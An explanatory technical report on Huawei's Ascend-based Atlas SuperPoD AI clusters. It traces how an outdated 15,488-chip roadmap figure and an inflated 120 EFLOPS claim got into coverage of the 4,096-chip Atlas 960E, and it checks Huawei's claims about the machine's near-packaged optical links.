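# Huawei's Atlas 960 clusters: the 15,488-chip design, optical networking and the plan for a million processors

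## Why Huawei joins thousands of chips into one machine

Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computers. It launched its first artificial intelligence chip in 2018 under the name Ascend, and it sells Ascend chips inside Atlas servers and much larger Atlas machines. It launched the newest of these large machines, the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, at its annual conference in Shanghai in September 2026. The machine links up to 4,096 Ascend chips so closely that software can treat them as one computer, according to the company's announcement, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026). Huawei also wants to connect many such machines into clusters of up to a million chips.

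Huawei joins thousands of chips into one machine partly for reasons that apply to anyone who runs very large AI models, and partly to make up for weaker chips. US export controls keep it from using the best chip factories, so each of its chips is less powerful than the equivalent from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market.

### What an AI chip does, and how to count its speed

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, spends most of its running time multiplying large tables of numbers. The biggest models have trillions of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. An AI accelerator is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications in parallel, but it is less flexible than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Huawei calls its accelerators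 neural processing units (NPUs), and Chinese reports usually count them as "cards".

The usual measure of speed is FLOPS, the number of additions or multiplications per second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 of them and one EFLOPS is 10^18. These figures mean little without the number format, which sets how many bits the computer uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes each number coarser, but the same chip can do more operations per second because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. FP8 uses 8 bits per number, while FP4 uses 4, which allows only sixteen possible patterns. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, by Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (2025), lists the Ascend 950 chip at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. A thousand of these chips therefore make a machine of 1 EFLOPS in FP8 or 2 EFLOPS in FP4.

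In the same keynote, Xu gave the speed of an older 384-chip machine as 300 PFLOPS without naming a number format. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* lists that machine's chip, the Ascend 910C, at up to 780 TFLOPS (0.78 PFLOPS) in a 16-bit format. Multiplying that by 384 gives almost exactly 300 PFLOPS, so Xu's figure is a 16-bit one. It isn't directly comparable with the 16 EFLOPS at FP4 that he specified for the full-size Atlas 950. The newer figure is about fifty times higher, but the newer machine has about 21 times as many chips and works on numbers a quarter as wide.

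High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, supplies the chip's arithmetic units with data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes it as stacked memory dies right next to the logic die that does the computing, connected to it by thousands of very short wires. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 for training models and generating text, has 144 GB of HBM in Xu's specification and can read it at 4 TB a second. At 1 PFLOPS, the chip can do 250 operations for every byte it reads. Work that reuses each number many times keeps the arithmetic units busy. Generating an answer word by word reuses numbers much less, because the chip has to read through the model's weights again and again, so memory speed can matter more than PFLOPS.

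### Why a large model needs many chips

Just storing a model with 10 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes 10 TB, or the HBM of 70 950DT chips. Training needs far more memory. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026) explains that the memory must then also hold gradients (the correction that each training step computes for each weight), the optimiser's state (running averages of past corrections) and the intermediate results of the calculation. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter even without the intermediate results, so 10 trillion parameters need 160 TB, or more than 1,100 chips.

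Time is the other constraint, because a single chip running at 1 PFLOPS without pause would take about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

Engineers therefore split the work across chips, usually in several ways at once, and each split creates traffic between them. Several copies of the model can process different batches of text, but the copies must average their corrections after each step. Different chips can hold different layers of the network and pass results from one to the next. When a single layer is too big or too slow for one chip, several chips can each compute part of it and combine their partial sums, many times within one step. Many current models also use a "mixture of experts", in which the network contains many sub-networks and sends each fragment of text to only a few of them, so data must travel to the chips that hold those sub-networks and back.

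In most of these schemes, no chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished. 母 (2026), in *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, reports that Xu told journalists in September 2026 that a single card failing or suddenly slowing down can do great damage to a training run. Such problems are common at scale. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, cites the 419 interruptions as evidence against conventional clusters.

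Engineers measure the losses with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a machine's peak arithmetic that goes into useful model computation. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 1 PFLOPS at FP8, has a theoretical peak of 100 EFLOPS. Huawei's simulations, which 陈 reports, suggest that in a cluster of this size communication can take up more than 40% of the training time and that MFU is often below 30%. At 30%, the cluster does 30 EFLOPS of useful work, and its owner has paid for the equivalent of 70,000 chips that contribute nothing. Huawei sells a remedy for this problem, so its simulated figures deserve some caution. They also imply that communication causes only part of the loss, because the chips would be running at about half their peak even in the remaining 60% of the time.

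### Scale-up, scale-out and the SuperPoD

The standard building block used to be a server with eight accelerators, according to 钛媒体's *黄仁勋，给中国超节点带货*. Fast direct links connected the chips inside the server. To get more computing power, a data centre bought more servers and connected them over a network, which engineers call scaling out. Data sent between servers has to travel as messages, which software packs at one end and unpacks at the other.

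Scaling up means adding chips to the group joined by the fast links. In the full version, a chip in the group can also read another chip's memory directly, by address, much as it reads its own.

Xu's favourite example is the NVL72, Nvidia's cabinet of 72 GPUs. According to figures he gave in September 2026, data moves at 1.8 TB a second inside the cabinet and 0.2 TB a second outside it, so a 9 GB transfer takes 5 milliseconds inside and 45 outside. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one fast group. When the group is too small for that, the heaviest traffic has to use the slower network and the MFU drops.

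SuperPoD is Huawei's name for a very large scale-up group. Huawei (2025) defines it as "a single logical machine" made up of multiple physical ones. Translations from Chinese usually say "supernode", and by mid-2026 so many Chinese firms were advertising supernodes that the industry felt the need for a definition. A white paper from 38 organisations, which 陈 summarises, requires an efficient protocol that tightly connects the computing nodes and memory addresses that run across the physical boundaries between them. A room full of servers on a good network does not meet the second condition. In *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks* (Cao, 2026), the head of one Shanghai computing provider similarly complains that people mistake having enough GPUs in one place for having a supernode.

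A SuperCluster is many SuperPoDs connected by a further network. In TMTPost's interview *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, Xu compared it to a cloud service, in that software coordinates machines that remain separate. Huawei scales up within each SuperPoD and scales out by connecting them.

Most buyers don't need a machine this large. 虎嗅网's *国产AI芯片竞争从单卡转向系统级* (2026) reports that some in the Chinese industry see the rush to supernodes as partly an arms race, since most commercial uses need only 8 to 16 cards. Caixin's *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* (2026) lists insufficient demand among the obstacles, along with complexity and cost. Demand for the largest machines comes mainly from a few laboratories. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, expects six or seven laboratories in China to be training models of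 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

### How export controls left Huawei with weaker chips

On 16 May 2019, the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to listed firms (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). Huawei released the Ascend 910 that year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured it on a then-modern process. Sanctions in the following years forced Huawei to have SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, make later Ascend generations (Tom's Hardware).

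Export controls also prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. As a result, SMIC fits fewer transistors, and so fewer arithmetic units, into the same area. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips at about 224 million.

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so making a chip more powerful by enlarging it quickly becomes expensive on a less mature process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged SMIC's newest process unsuitable for large data-centre chips for this reason. Epoch AI believes Huawei uses that process for the Ascend 950, and notes that Huawei cut the two logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each. If both are right, the smaller dies probably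 make the chip feasible, but they also limit how powerful it can be.

Huawei's other disadvantage is memory. It can no longer buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) freely from leading makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, cited by Epoch AI, still found HBM from the two Korean firms, along with logic dies from TSMC. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's foreign supplies to stockpiling and smuggling.

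According to published specifications, an Ascend 950DT does FP8 arithmetic at roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Xu said a single Huawei chip lags behind Nvidia's because sanctions prevent Huawei from manufacturing at TSMC (quoted in China Daily, 2025).

### "You use five chips? I can use ten"

In the September 2025 keynote, Xu said that Huawei lacks access to advanced process nodes, the newest generations of chip manufacturing, and had therefore decided to look for breakthroughs in combining chips. He told TMTPost, "You use five chips? I can use ten." He argued that because AI computing is parallel, more chips can make up for weaker ones, and that only SuperPoDs and clusters would let Huawei get round the limits of Chinese chipmaking. In March 2026, *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (Li, 2026) quoted almost the same sentence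 from him.

By September 2026 the emphasis had changed. Xu told Chinese journalists that there was nothing wrong with Huawei's chip design, that the domestic manufacturing process was holding it back, and that Huawei already led the world in joining chips into one computer. He also told the international press that Chinese chips "may be less advanced", but "at least their supply is assured".

He also changed his account of where the idea came from. In 2025 he called it innovation under duress. A year later he said that the research had begun before the sanctions and that the whole industry would end up taking the same approach. The dates don't show which account is right, because he says work on UnifiedBus, the protocol that links the chips, started in 2019, the year the US put Huawei on the Entity List. But he has a point about the industry, since Nvidia moved from eight-chip servers to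 a 72-GPU cabinet in 2024 even though it can use TSMC's best processes. Nvidia had earlier announced a 256-GPU system that never reached mass production, which TMTPost attributes to cost, power consumption and unreliable optical parts.

That gives Xu's case only limited support. If everyone gains from joining chips, Huawei catches up only by joining more of them than Nvidia does, or by joining them better. Ten half-strength chips match five full-strength ones on paper, but they have more data to exchange, and if that lowers the MFU from 40% to 32%, they do the work of only four. They also need more floor space and electricity, and twice as many chips must be manufactured.

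The first machine in this line was the Atlas 900 A3 of March 2025, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. The next is the Atlas 950, which has up to 8,192 chips on Xu's 2025 roadmap. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) described a version with 1,024 chips in July 2026. Xu also promised 15,488 chips for the Atlas 960, and the Atlas 960E that Huawei launched a year after the roadmap holds up to 4,096.

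## What Huawei announced in September 2026, and where the figure of 15,488 comes from

The machine Huawei launched on 17 September 2026 can have up to 4,096 chips, but some reports said 15,488. That figure comes from Xu's 2025 roadmap for the Atlas 960, a larger design due at the end of 2027. One headline also said the 15,488 chips would reach 120 EFLOPS, about twice what Huawei's specifications allow.

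### The machine David Wang launched

David Wang, a rotating chairman of Huawei like Xu, presented the Atlas 960E SuperPoD in a keynote at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference. According to Huawei's release, carried by newswit, the full configuration of 4,096 NPUs reaches 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 EFLOPS in FP4. In *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, a detailed Chinese account of the speech, 杨 (2026) adds that the machine has up to 1 PB (1,000 TB) of HBM. Huawei intends the machine for training and running models with 10 trillion parameters. These figures are all specifications, and the release gives no measured training speed.

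Dividing Huawei's totals by 4,096 gives about 1.95 PFLOPS per chip in FP8 and 3.9 in FP4. In his September 2025 roadmap, Xu promised 2 and 4 PFLOPS for the Ascend 960, so the chip seems to have kept its planned speed and Huawei seems to have rounded the totals down. The roadmap also listed 288 GB of memory for the 960, twice as much as for the 950DT, and 4,096 such chips would hold 1.18 PB. Huawei's "up to 1 PB" may be that figure rounded down, or the chips may have closer to 256 GB each.

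The totals of 8 and 16 EFLOPS are the same as those Xu had specified for the previous machine, the Atlas 950, at its full size of 8,192 chips. The 960E is therefore specified to match the computing performance of a full-size Atlas 950 with half as many chips. Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) reports that the maximum rose from 1,024 cards in the previous generation to 4,096, which is still half the maximum in the roadmap for the Atlas 950.

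### The roadmap of September 2025

Xu announced the larger machine, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD (without the E), in the keynote where he set out three years of Ascend chips and the SuperPoDs Huawei would build from them. It was to have up to 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in 220 cabinets, 176 for computing and 44 for communications. That works out at 88 chips per compute cabinet. The cabinets would cover 2,200 square metres, about a third of a football pitch. Xu specified 30 EFLOPS in FP8, 60 in FP4 and 4,460 TB of memory, and gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the date.

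These figures come from multiplying the chip's specifications by 15,488. At 2 PFLOPS and 288 GB each, the chips together provide 31 EFLOPS and 4,460 TB of memory. By Xu's own numbers, interconnect bandwidth roughly doubles from the Atlas 950, from about 16 to 34 PB a second. Computing power and memory rise nearly fourfold, because there are almost twice as many chips and each has twice the speed and memory. Xu, however, said that all three would double.

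Xu also gave throughput figures in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which can't come from simple multiplication. He expected the Atlas 950 to process 4.91 million tokens a second in training and the Atlas 960 to process 15.9 million. That is about 600 and 1,030 per chip, so doubling the chip's speed would raise its training output by a factor of about 1.7. The step from the older 384-chip machine looks worse. Xu claimed a 17-fold improvement in training for the Atlas 950, which has 21 times as many chips, so each new chip would do about a fifth less training work than each old one. He named neither the model nor the number format, and the comparison isn't fair if the newer machine was running a larger model. Still, Huawei didn't project that training speed would grow in step with the specifications. The projections were better for inference (running a finished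 model), at 19.6 million tokens a second on the Atlas 950 and 80.5 million on the Atlas 960, slightly more than double per chip.

In the keynote, Xu gave a date for every product and made clear that some were still in development. Huawei's shorter press release of the same day left the dates out. It listed the Atlas 950, with 8,192 NPUs, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488, among the company's newest products and described them as "currently the most powerful SuperPoDs in the world", although the Atlas 950 was more than a year away and the Atlas 960 more than two. Nothing in the release indicated that the figure of 15,488 described a planned product.

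### How the old number came back as news

杨's account, which gave the figure of 4,096 cards, appeared just after 2 p.m. on launch day. Less than two hours later, the Russian technology site iXBT published *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026), which reported that Huawei had presented a system of 15,488 chips, 220 racks and about 2,200 square metres. All three figures are in Xu's 2025 keynote. The article also says that Huawei's interconnect joins up to 4,000 processors in one SuperPoD, roughly the size of the machine Wang had actually launched. A single SuperPoD can't have both maximums, so the article must have combined details of two machines. It also describes UnifiedBus 2.0 as new, although Huawei had released that specification in September 2025.

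Jin credits Huawei Central, a news site about Huawei products, so the merging may have happened there. The article also describes the current Atlas 950 as an 8,192-chip machine, but the earlier piece it links to on the same site, Jin (2026), *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, has 1,024 chips in its subheading.

Four days after the launch, Tom's Hardware published *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The rest of the headline includes "15,488-chip Atlas clusters" and the 120 EFLOPS figure. On the same day, TechRadar, which belongs to the same publisher, ran *Huawei's newer systems can support models containing 10 trillion parameters* (Udinmwen, 2026), which describes the 960E as having "over 4,000 NPUs".

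Much of the confusion probably comes from the names. Huawei's 2026 machine is the Atlas 960E SuperPoD and its 2025 one is the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, but most reports dropped the "E". The Chinese accounts call the new machine the Ascend 960 supernode, as does TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) uses the 2025 name, "Atlas 960 SuperPoD", and gives no chip count. Huawei was also inconsistent, writing "Atlas 960 system" in its other release of 17 September, distributed by Media OutReach Newswire.

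The mistake may have arisen because a reporter needed a chip count and took it from the wrong year. According to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), Wang did not say how many chips a single supernode could connect. 杨's report and Huawei's release both give 4,096, but a reporter relying on Reuters' account of the speech would have had to look elsewhere for the number. This is a guess, though it would explain why the cabinet and floor-area figures were carried over with the chip count.

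Huawei's translators added slightly to the confusion. In the Chinese transcript of Xu's round table with journalists, which 母 published, Xu says that Huawei *exhibited* the Ascend 950 and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at the 2026 conference. According to the English summary from Media OutReach Newswire, Huawei *announced* them there, although it had already announced them a year earlier.

### The 120 EFLOPS

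At the Ascend 960's planned speed, 15,488 chips give 31 EFLOPS in FP8 and 62 in FP4. The 960E's published totals give nearly the same figures, about 30 and 60. To reach 120 EFLOPS, each chip would need 7.75 PFLOPS, almost twice its speed in the fastest format Huawei lists.

The figure of 15,488 does not appear in Xu's keynote or the release on the 960E. It is also missing from the launch reports by 杨, AsiaOne and ABC News, and from 林's (2026) fuller analysis, *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程*.

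The figure of about 120 EFLOPS could have arisen in several ways. The roadmap lists the Ascend 970, due in 2028, at 8 PFLOPS in FP4, so 15,488 of them would reach 124 EFLOPS, but Xu announced no such machine. Someone may have mistaken the 60 EFLOPS FP4 figure for an FP8 one and doubled it to convert it to FP4. The number may instead describe several machines together, since the headline refers to "clusters" and four of the 15,488-chip SuperPoDs would reach 120 EFLOPS in FP8. Huawei's announcements give no reason to prefer any of these explanations. For a single Atlas 960 SuperPoD, 120 EFLOPS is about four times too high in FP8 and twice too high in FP4. For the 960E that Huawei launched, it is seven and a half times too high even in FP4.

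### Plan and product

The Atlas 950 had already changed in a similar way between plan and product. The table compares both generations. Every speed in it is a specification or is calculated from one.

| | Atlas 950 as planned, September 2025 | Atlas 950 as shown, July to October 2026 | Atlas 960 as planned, September 2025 | Atlas 960E as launched, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPUs | up to 8,192 | 1,024 | up to 15,488 | up to 4,096 |
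| Compute cabinets | 128 | 16 | 176 | not given |
| All cabinets | 160 | not given | 220 | not given |
| Speed in FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 1 EFLOPS (calculated) | 30 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
| Speed in FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 2 EFLOPS | 60 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS |
| Memory | 1,152 TB | 256 TB, "unified" | 4,460 TB | up to 1 PB of HBM |
| Availability | fourth quarter of 2026 | volume supply from the end of 2026 or early 2027 | fourth quarter of 2027 | no date given |
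| Source | Xu | ChinaTechNews; Media OutReach Newswire | Xu | newswit; 杨 |

In its release for the MWC trade fair in Barcelona, Huawei (2026) still described the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as connecting up to 8,192 NPUs. The machine the public first saw, in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, had 1,024 (Li, 2026, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*). Both numbers were still in use in October, when ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gave 8,192 as the limit of the architecture and 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets as the configuration for a conference in Jinan.

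The machine on display has 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, or 64 per cabinet, the same density as in Xu's plan. It looks like one-eighth of the original design, with no other obvious difference in the compute cabinets. A customer with the floor space might in principle add the other 112 compute cabinets, plus the communications cabinets to connect them. The displayed machine's 256 TB of memory can't all be HBM, because 1,024 chips with 144 GB each have only 147 TB. The rest is presumably ordinary memory attached to the machine's other processors, which makes the total hard to compare with the 1,152 TB in the plan.

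Mixing up the two configurations produces claims that are wrong by a factor of eight. ChinaTechNews gives a peak of 2 EFLOPS in FP4 for the architecture that joins up to 8,192 chips, but that is the speed of the small version. Jin's July headline makes the opposite mistake, describing the Atlas 950 as several times faster than Nvidia's NVL144, which Nvidia had planned for the second half of 2026. Xu had claimed 6.7 times the computing power of an NVL144, but for 8,192 chips. By the same reckoning, the 1,024-chip machine on the stand had about 0.84 times the computing power of one NVL144.

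### Does Huawei still plan the 15,488-chip machine?

Huawei has not publicly cancelled the larger Atlas 960, which is planned for the fourth quarter of 2027, so its absence from the 2026 launch is weak evidence that it has been dropped. The E in the new name could mean that the 960E is one of several versions and that a plain Atlas 960 will follow, but Huawei doesn't explain the letter in its release.

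At the round table on launch day, Xu recalled that he had presented the roadmap, including SuperPoDs and clusters, a year earlier. He said the real challenge was to make thousands or tens of thousands of processors work as one computer. That range includes 15,488, but he neither repeated nor withdrew the figure, and the published accounts of the session don't mention anyone asking him about it.

Liao Heng of HiSilicon published a paper on the architecture the same month, *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026). It gives the size of a SuperPoD, which it calls a "SuperNode", as "more than eight thousand nodes", which fits the full-size Atlas 950. It mentions neither the Atlas 960 nor a SuperPoD of 15,488 chips. Liao argues that a SuperPoD can grow if both the switches and the chips have more ports. The number of chips that can reach one another through a single switch depends on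 the two port counts multiplied together, so doubling the ports on each chip doubles that number. Xu's roadmap gave the Ascend 960 twice as many ports as the 950. By Liao's argument, the 960 generation should allow a larger SuperPoD than the 950, and the 960E's limit of 4,096 would then be a choice about this product rather than the chip's maximum.

However, Huawei now seems to plan around SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips. Wang used that size in the keynote when he presented the results of a simulated 100,000-chip cluster, according to 杨. Xu had promised 8,192 chips for the Atlas 950, but ten months later Huawei showed 1,024, and the larger number remained as a description of what the design could do. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question, but the 15,488-chip machine may likewise remain an upper limit that Huawei keeps in its literature and no customer orders.

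The smaller SuperPoD matters for Huawei's strategy because chips exchange data fastest within a SuperPoD. Huawei gave a maximum cluster size of about a million NPUs in both 2025 and 2026. Xu's 2025 design would have reached that size with about 65 SuperPoDs, while the 960E needs 244. On the 960E, any job that needs more than 4,096 chips has to send some of its traffic between SuperPoDs, whereas the 2025 design would have kept jobs of up to 15,488 chips inside one.

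### When the chips are due, and what existed at the launch

Huawei says the chips themselves are ahead of schedule. Xu's roadmap had a single date for the Ascend 960, the fourth quarter of 2027. Wang split the chip into two versions, as Huawei had done with the 950. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. In the 950 generation, the PR version has cheaper memory than the DT training chip and handles recommendation systems and the first stage of inference, in which a model processes its prompt. Wang expects the Ascend 970 in 2028, as in the roadmap, and a new Ascend 980 in 2029. He said computing power would keep doubling.

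杨 describes the chips as "ready" in those quarters, while AsiaOne says Huawei is "launching" them, but neither word indicates when customers will receive a complete SuperPoD. The 950 generation gives some idea of how long that could take. Xu told the round table that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still under test and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, on the roadmap's schedule or slightly behind it. Wang said on the same day that Ascend 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale. Both statements can be true if the machines in use have the 950PR, which went on sale first, although Xu also said that the supply of that chip was not very large.

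If both dates hold, the 960DT will be ready within about three months of its predecessor starting to ship in volume. ABC News quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that Huawei had "achieved this upgrade in just a year". The two announcements were a year apart, but in September 2026 the training version of the older machine had yet to reach customers in quantity, and Xu said the hardware Huawei exhibited at the conference was the Atlas 950.

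Huawei's release on its computing architecture mentions only one piece of new-generation hardware that physically existed, an Atlas 960 system with near-packaged optics that was "currently under testing". The release doesn't give the number of chips in that system. The system presumably runs on early samples, since the 960DT was still at least three months from being ready. 林 points out that a cluster of a million cards was also still a planning goal. Customers could not yet buy the 960E, and Huawei had not said when they could.

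## How the optical links work and what they save

The Atlas 960E sends data between its cabinets as light, using about 5,500 optical parts called Hi-ONE where a conventional design would need 48,000 modules. In the release carried by newswit, Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts of power. The bandwidth figures are consistent with one another. The power saving is plausible, though it would be smaller compared with a design that used more efficient modules. The reliability figures rest on assumptions that Huawei has not published.

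### Why copper runs out of reach

An electrical link consists of lanes, each a pair of wires or copper tracks on a circuit board. To send more data through a lane, engineers change the voltage more times per second. Fast-changing signals fade sooner in copper because the current concentrates near the wire's surface and the insulation absorbs more of the energy. Modern links also use four voltage levels instead of two, a code called PAM4. This lets each pulse carry two bits, but the levels are closer together and easier to confuse.

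*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) puts the reach of a plain copper cable at just under a metre at 200 Gbit/s per lane. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) projects a reach of only tens of centimetres at the next doubling of speed, to 448 Gbit/s. Cables with built-in electronics reach further but use more power. Nvidia's NVL72 stays within copper's reach because it is a single cabinet. It contains more than 5,000 copper cables with a total length of 3.2 km.

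At the Atlas 950's density of 64 chips per compute cabinet, 4,096 chips would fill 64 cabinets. At the planned Atlas 960's density of 88, they would fill 47. Most of those cabinets are too far apart to connect with copper. Glass fibre loses less than 0.3 decibels per kilometre, so light loses about 0.2% of its power over 30 metres.

### The path of one bit

Inside the sending chip, data travels on hundreds of slow lanes, each carrying about 4 Gbit/s. A circuit at the chip's edge, the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), merges about fifty of these lanes into one 200 Gbit/s lane. A copper track then carries the signal across the circuit board to the optical part, where a driver amplifies it and applies it to a modulator. The modulator varies the brightness of a steady laser beam in step with the signal's voltage.

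At the far end of the fibre, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current. An amplifier converts the current into a usable voltage, and another SerDes splits the bits across slow lanes again. Some designs have no separate modulator and vary the laser's brightness directly. Huawei lists both compound-semiconductor and silicon photonic chips among Hi-ONE's components, which suggests that compound-semiconductor lasers feed silicon modulators.

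The copper track on the board degrades the signal far more than the fibre does. Kohli and Teissier put the loss at 22 decibels between a processor and a module at the edge of the board, so less than 1% of the signal's power arrives. An ordinary optical module therefore contains a digital signal processor (DSP), which reconstructs the bits before they reach the modulator. The DSP uses a lot of power, adds delay and is the most expensive component in the module.

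If the optics sit close enough to the chip, the signal is clean enough to drive the modulator directly, without a DSP. Huawei's release on Hi-ONE (2026) says that removing the DSP cuts power by about 66% and latency by about 90%. ServerNews' *Huawei разработала модуль NPO с пропускной способностью до 7,2 Тбит/с* (2026) gives the latency as 10 nanoseconds instead of 100. Light travels about 18 metres through fibre in the 90 nanoseconds saved. ServerNews also reports that the main chip takes over the DSP's functions, so part of the power use moves to that chip.

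### Three places to put the optics

For more than twenty years data centres have mostly used pluggable modules, which slide into sockets at the edge of a board or on the front of a switch. The socket is 15 to 30 cm from the chip, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. A technician can replace a failed module while the machine runs.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) put the optical engine inside the same package as the processor or switch chip. This removes most of the copper track, but it also places lasers or modulators next to a chip that gives off hundreds of watts. Yi and Wilkerson (2026) point out in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* that some optical components drift when the temperature changes by a few degrees. One faulty optical interface can also require replacing the whole package or board. Manufacturing losses multiply too, because one defective part spoils an assembly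 of several good ones.

Near-packaged optics (NPO) keep the engine as a separate part on the circuit board. The 960E converts signals to light a few centimetres from the edge of the accelerator card, according to Xinhua. The track is short enough that it doesn't need a DSP, and a technician can still replace the engine without replacing the chip.

| | Pluggable module | Near-packaged optics | Co-packaged optics |
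|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical path | 15–30 cm | a few centimetres | within the package |
| Energy per bit, including the chip's SerDes | 13.5 or 21 pJ | no independent figure | 8 or 12 pJ |
| Heat | well away from the chip | near the chip, but in a separate part | shared with the chip |
| Replacement | swap the module from outside | swap the engine on the board | may require a new package or board |

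A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule, and a link that uses 1 pJ per bit draws one watt for every terabit per second. The lower energy figures come from Kohli and Teissier, and the higher ones from Bernadskiy and colleagues. Both papers promote newer kinds of optics, and Bernadskiy's team works for Lightmatter, which sells them, so neither team has much reason to present pluggable modules favorably. Their absolute figures differ, but both papers put the saving from co-packaging at a little over 40%.

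A cheaper way to save power is to remove the DSP from the pluggable module and leave the module where it is. These "linear" modules use 30 to 50% less power than ordinary ones, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the network equipment maker Arista, argues that they match co-packaged optics on power for the coming generation, without the complexity. Their weak point is the long copper track on the circuit board, which Bechtolsheim would bypass with cables that run above the board.

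Huawei prefers NPO mainly because it considers CPO too expensive and too hard to maintain for mass adoption now, and because existing suppliers can already make NPO parts, according to *Huawei believes NPO is the optimal choice*. But SemiAnalysis calls NPO an interim step toward true co-packaging, according to James (2026) in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground*, although analysts expect it to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

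### Copper for short links, light for long ones

Huawei's design rule is to use copper for short links and optics for long ones. Copper uses less energy over short distances and has no laser to wear out. Kohli and Teissier put the total energy use of a passive copper link of up to a metre at 5 pJ per bit, well below either kind of optics in the table.

The 960E's "orthogonal" layout shortens the copper paths further. According to 陈, compute boards and switch boards meet at right angles and plug directly into each other, so the signal needs no cable between them.

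A rough calculation suggests that copper carries a large share of the traffic. Xu's 2025 roadmap gives each Ascend 960 chip about 2.2 TB a second of interconnect bandwidth, or 17.6 Tbit/s. If that counts both directions, 4,096 chips can send 36 Pbit/s (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). An optical link needs an engine at each end, so sending all of this traffic optically would take 72 Pbit/s of engine capacity. The 960E has a little over half of that. Unless the chips in this machine have slower links than those in the roadmap, much of the bandwidth must stay within the cabinets.

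### The laser inside Hi-ONE

Most makers of co-packaged and near-packaged optics put the laser in a separate plug-in module, where it stays cool and is easy to replace, and a fibre carries its light to the modulators in the optical engine. Huawei builds the laser into Hi-ONE, so the machine doesn't need those modules and fibres. This leaves fewer connectors that can collect dust and fewer joints where light can be lost.

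Lasers fail more often than copper connections, Bernadskiy and colleagues note, and heat changes both their efficiency and their wavelength. A built-in laser has to work a few centimetres from a hot processor. The 960E's full liquid cooling probably helps, but Huawei has published no temperature or lifetime figures for the lasers. When a laser fails permanently, the operator has to replace an engine that carries as much traffic as nine ordinary modules.

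### Checking the bandwidth and the power

Each Hi-ONE has 36 lanes of 200 Gbit/s, for a total of 7.2 Tbit/s. (Huawei's release on the part has "7.2 TB/s", with a capital B for bytes, which would be eight times as much.) Together, 5,500 of them carry 39.6 Pbit/s, while the 48,000 modules they replace, at 800 Gbit/s each, would carry 38.4 Pbit/s. The 3% difference could be rounding or a few spare lanes. TechNode's launch report has 40,000 modules, but those would carry only 32 Pbit/s, so 48,000 is almost certainly right.

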